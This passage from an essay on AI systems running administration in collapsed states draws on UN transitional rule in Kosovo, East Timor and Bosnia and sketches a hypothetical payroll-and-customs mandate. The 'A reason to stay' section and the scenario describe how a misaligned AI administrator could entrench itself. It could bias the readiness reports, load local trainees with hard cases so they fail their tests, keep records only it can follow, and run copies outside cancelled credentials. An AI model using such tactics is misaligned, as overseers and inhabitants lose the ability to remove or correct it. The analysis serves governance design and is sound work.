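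Software permissions could make such limits firmer than they were in Bosnia, where the High Representative could reinterpret a clause. A customs system with no access to police databases cannot simply decide to run the police, unless it is capable enough to break in. People might still widen its powers for it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes three ways this could happen:

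- A parliament that likes the system's results keeps giving it more work. Rost's answer is a constitution that makes this difficult.
- The system exceeds its mandate in a crisis, and everyone approves afterwards. Rules agreed before the crisis might prevent this.
- The boundary between two fields is too vague to hold. An independent body would have to settle it.

Bosnia had none of these protections when the High Representative began making laws. The second premise is therefore likely to hold for AI unless someone takes care with the drafting.

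### Practice and teaching

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares reliance on AI to electing representatives. Citizens can leave law-making to representatives and still govern themselves, as long as they can understand, criticise and replace them. Not everyone needs to be an expert, but a country needs some people who can build AI systems and others who can interpret or challenge what the systems do.

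*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions would have good reason to keep the AI. The paper offers arguments for this threshold but no measurements. If the threshold exists, a failed state could be past it on the first day of AI administration because it has so few experienced officials.

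An AI system could be a far better teacher than the UN was. Police cadets in East Timor often could not ask their UN mentors a question. An AI system that worked well in the local language could explain every decision to a trainee at any hour.

The earlier model of local ability, *L*, left out teaching. Suppose teaching adds 0.1(1 − *L*) a year, half of what people would learn by doing all the work themselves. If outsiders do 90% of the work, ability levels off at about 0.73, compared with 0.31 without teaching, but it passes 0.7 only in the sixteenth year. If local people do 60% of the work and nobody teaches them, ability passes 0.7 in the ninth year. The rates are invented, and a brilliant teacher might do better, but the drafters of a mandate should not count on teaching to replace practice.

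### Accountability

An AI administrator could be easier to hold to account than UNMIK was. Courts often cannot tell whether an expert agency made the right decision, but Caputo points out that they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. An AI system could record the evidence it considered and its reasons in every case. Caputo thinks that methods for inspecting AI systems might eventually reveal more about why they act than anyone can learn about why a human official does.

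The case for immunity is also much weaker for an AI administrator, because even a biased judge could not imprison it. The developer and the sponsoring state could still lose money in court, so they would probably ask for the kind of protection that Order 17 gave contractors in Iraq.

Rost explains why accountability could instead collapse. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint a new one, so one check can work while another is weak. If an AI system far surpassed its overseers, every check would depend on their ability to judge its work, so all would weaken together. Rost is writing about superintelligent AI, in a setting where lower levels of government keep most of their authority. In a collapsed state, the overseers might be so few and inexperienced that a much less capable system would weaken every check in the same way.

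Appeals may not solve this. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns of "governance by no one", where people cannot get reasons for a decision, find out who is responsible or have it reconsidered. *Policy myopia* adds that a formal right to object can make matters worse, because it reassures people enough that they delegate more, even though almost no objection succeeds and the auditors are also AI systems.

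Governing well would not by itself give an AI system the right to govern. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing best makes someone the boss. Joseph Raz's theory is more favorable to AI rule, because it treats an authority as legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But Rost points out that people must be able to judge the authority's record, which is difficult when there is no other government to compare it with. Philip Pettit's test is stricter, since he thinks people are unfree under anyone who could interfere with them at will, however kindly that ruler behaves. UNMIK would also have failed Pettit's test, so his objection applies to outside rule in general.

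A survey experiment shows how people might react to AI in government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave about 1,200 people in Britain short descriptions of how officials or AI systems might handle taxes, welfare and bail. Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also made people feel less in control. Among participants who also read a warning that the state could become dependent on AI, 81.6% felt a loss of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials.

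Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency hide a later loss of control. Their participants, however, live in a country with a working government, and people who have gone a year without a salary might care much more about getting paid.

### Most administrations left

The last premise is the weakest. Ford and Oppenheim list five UN missions that held this degree of authority, and only UNMIK is still open. The CPA closed too, and so did UNTAET, although East Timor fits the first four premises quite well. Some administrators probably left too soon, and UNMIK and the High Representative's office have stayed open mostly because outside powers disagree.

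Outside rule does not automatically perpetuate itself. Human administrators often left because their sponsors ran out of money or patience, but AI would weaken those pressures to leave.

| | Human administrators | AI system | Likely effect on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Foreign salaries for as long as they stay | Perhaps low, apart from security and equipment | Less pressure to leave |
| Rotation | Most go home after a few years | Could stay indefinitely, though an update might change its decisions | Fewer occasions to reconsider |
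| Sponsors | Grow tired of sending people | May hardly notice the system | Fewer early exits and more late ones |
| Copying | Each person works in one place | Copies could work in every district, or in several countries | Harder to remove completely; one fault could appear everywhere |
| Local staff | Need them to carry out decisions | Needs fewer of them | Inhabitants lose a way to end its rule |
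| Records | Often incomplete or confidential | Could log every decision | Easier for successors to take over |
| Teaching | Few mentors, many language problems | Could teach large numbers at once | Easier, if trainees also get practice |
| Giving up power | Depends on orders and politics | Designers could build it in | Easier, if the design works |

The row on local staff may matter most. When Kosovo's Assembly began to ignore UNMIK in 2008, Kosovars were already running the ministries. If an AI system had been paying the police and clearing imports, the Assembly would have needed another way to do both. As *Gradual Disempowerment* points out, even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services.

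The low cost of an AI administration encourages sponsors to stay too long, but it also has an advantage. The system could keep paying salaries after the troops had gone home, which might make an early military withdrawal less damaging to the population.

Designing an AI system to return power is a serious aim, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it will. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends AI systems that remain open to correction by a structure run by people, and that leave long-term questions about government to people. It also accepts that people would be in trouble if they deferred fully to a system that turned out to be seriously misaligned. Partial deference, in which people still do some tasks or can control the system, is less risky. Rost considers it an open question whether a system capable of resisting correction would accept it.

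### A reason to stay

UNMIK's staff had a personal interest in staying, but the mission could not extend its own mandate. A misaligned AI system might have a stronger motive to stay, because control of a government would help it pursue almost any goal.

An AI administrator could prolong its rule without disobeying an order. It could draft the report on whether local officials were ready to take over, choose the cases they practised on and keep the accounts in a form that only it could follow. Human administrators could do the same, but their colleagues might object or talk to a journalist. A single AI system working in every ministry would not face that risk.

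Kempkey and colleagues identify three reasons why outsiders might not stop a misbehaving system in a war zone. They might not see what it was doing, they might be unable to trace the harm to it, or there might be nobody with both safe access and the undisputed right to shut it down. The paper mentions two security incidents in July 2026 as recent cases of lost control, though neither involved a system that was governing anyone.

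Dependence on an AI administrator would not by itself prove a bad motive, since an honest system that did excellent work could cause it too. The overseers would find it hard to tell such a system from one with bad motives.

### Who could remove it?

The United States tried to remove an AI system from its government in early 2026. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months because Claude was already part of its military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the limits did not concern operational decisions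 (Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

When the Pentagon was ordered to stop using Claude, a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosted it on secure military networks, called replacing the model "simple" (Scientific American, *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). But recertifying the systems around it could take months, and some military users were stalling, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The military reportedly kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the order (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). A fragile state trying to replace an AI administrator might have none of the engineers, money or rival suppliers that the Pentagon had.

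In such a state, the local government, the sponsoring state or the developer might be able to block the system's removal. The local government has the best claim to decide, but *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) observes that states in the Global South often hold formal authority over systems that run on infrastructure they do not control. Even Albania's AI "minister" runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud, according to Asia Times. The sponsor could withdraw its money and troops, but it may have installed the system to protect its own interests.

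The developer could probably switch the system off most easily, and that power is dangerous because the developer could threaten to stop salary payments during a dispute over its fees. Permanent members of the Security Council have similarly used renewal votes to bargain over unrelated matters. A sensible mandate would let the local government and the sponsor each end the system's authority without the other's consent, and would require the developer to keep the service running for a notice period. A corrupt government could still remove the system to escape an audit, but requiring the sponsor's consent for every removal would let the sponsor keep the system in place against the inhabitants' wishes.

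### A hypothetical mandate

Suppose civil war destroys the government of a country of four million people. The Security Council authorises an AI system to run its payroll, pensions and customs. One state pays for the system and sends troops, and a private company supplies the software. The mandate has six clauses:

1. The system's authority is temporary and prepares for a national government to take over. It ends after 24 months unless the Council renews it.
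2. The system may pay salaries and pensions and collect customs duties. It may not make laws, detain anyone or direct armed force.
3. The system must give reasons for every refusal. A panel of human judges can overrule it and order the sponsor to pay compensation.
4. Local officials decide a quarter of all cases from start to finish. They take over the rest once they make mistakes in fewer than 5% of their cases.
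5. The national government, the sponsor and the Council can each cancel the system's authority.
6. The company must hand over all records in a form that other software can read.

The first clause follows a principle in the Institut de Droit International's *Territorial Administration by the United Nations* (2019) that UN rule should be temporary and be followed by a state. The third combines the duty to give reasons with Ford and Oppenheim's proposal for an arbitration body whose decisions would bind the administrator. The fifth uses a mechanism from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), in which cancelling the original authority invalidates every digital credential derived from it. This would also cut off any subordinate AI systems, whether or not they cooperated.

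The Council grants authority within weeks. The sponsor wants a phrase allowing "additional tasks" but drops the request after two members object, which leaves the second clause intact.

In the first year, salaries arrive on time, which had not happened in three years. When fuel runs short in the fifth month, the sponsor asks the system to ration it, and the Council approves this afterwards because nobody else can do the job. The limit on the system's powers has now failed in the second way Rost describes.

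Each month the system also suspends 3,000 of 200,000 salaries as suspicious, 1,000 of them wrongly. When a teacher appeals, the judges restore her pay and award her compensation, which UNMIK's advisory panel could not have ordered. But they can hear only 200 cases a month, so if all 1,000 people wrongly suspended appeal, the queue grows by 800 a month. The judges start using another AI system to sort the appeals. Before long they approve its suggestions without opening the files, so people can still appeal, but few get a human decision.

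The transfer clause gives local officials a quarter of the cases but does not specify who chooses those cases, so the system does. The officials make mistakes in 3% of ordinary cases and 15% of hard ones. If one case in ten is hard, their overall error rate is 4.2% and they pass. If the system raises the share to three in ten, explaining that the officials need the practice, their error rate rises to 6.6% and they fail. Nobody can tell whether the system is trying to teach them or to stay in power. If the judges drew the cases by lot, the system's motive would not matter, because it could not choose how many hard cases the officials received.

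**The attempted exit.** After 24 months the country has an elected government, and the Council lets the mandate expire on schedule. The government cancels the system's credentials, and the banks refuse its payment orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that cancellation cannot disable a copy made outside the authorised chain, but a bank that checked credentials would reject the copy's orders too. A remote customs post that had lost its connection might keep obeying the copy because it could not check.

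Salaries are due in nine days. The government has complete records, but its officials have never run the whole payroll. The finance minister hires the same company to run the same system, so the system still determines who gets paid even though the Council's mandate has ended on schedule. The new contract is an ordinary one, with no end date and no panel of judges.

Another clause might have prevented this by requiring local officials to run the whole payroll without the system for one month in every six, starting in the first year. Some salaries would have arrived late, and the Council would have had to decide at the start whether it could accept that.
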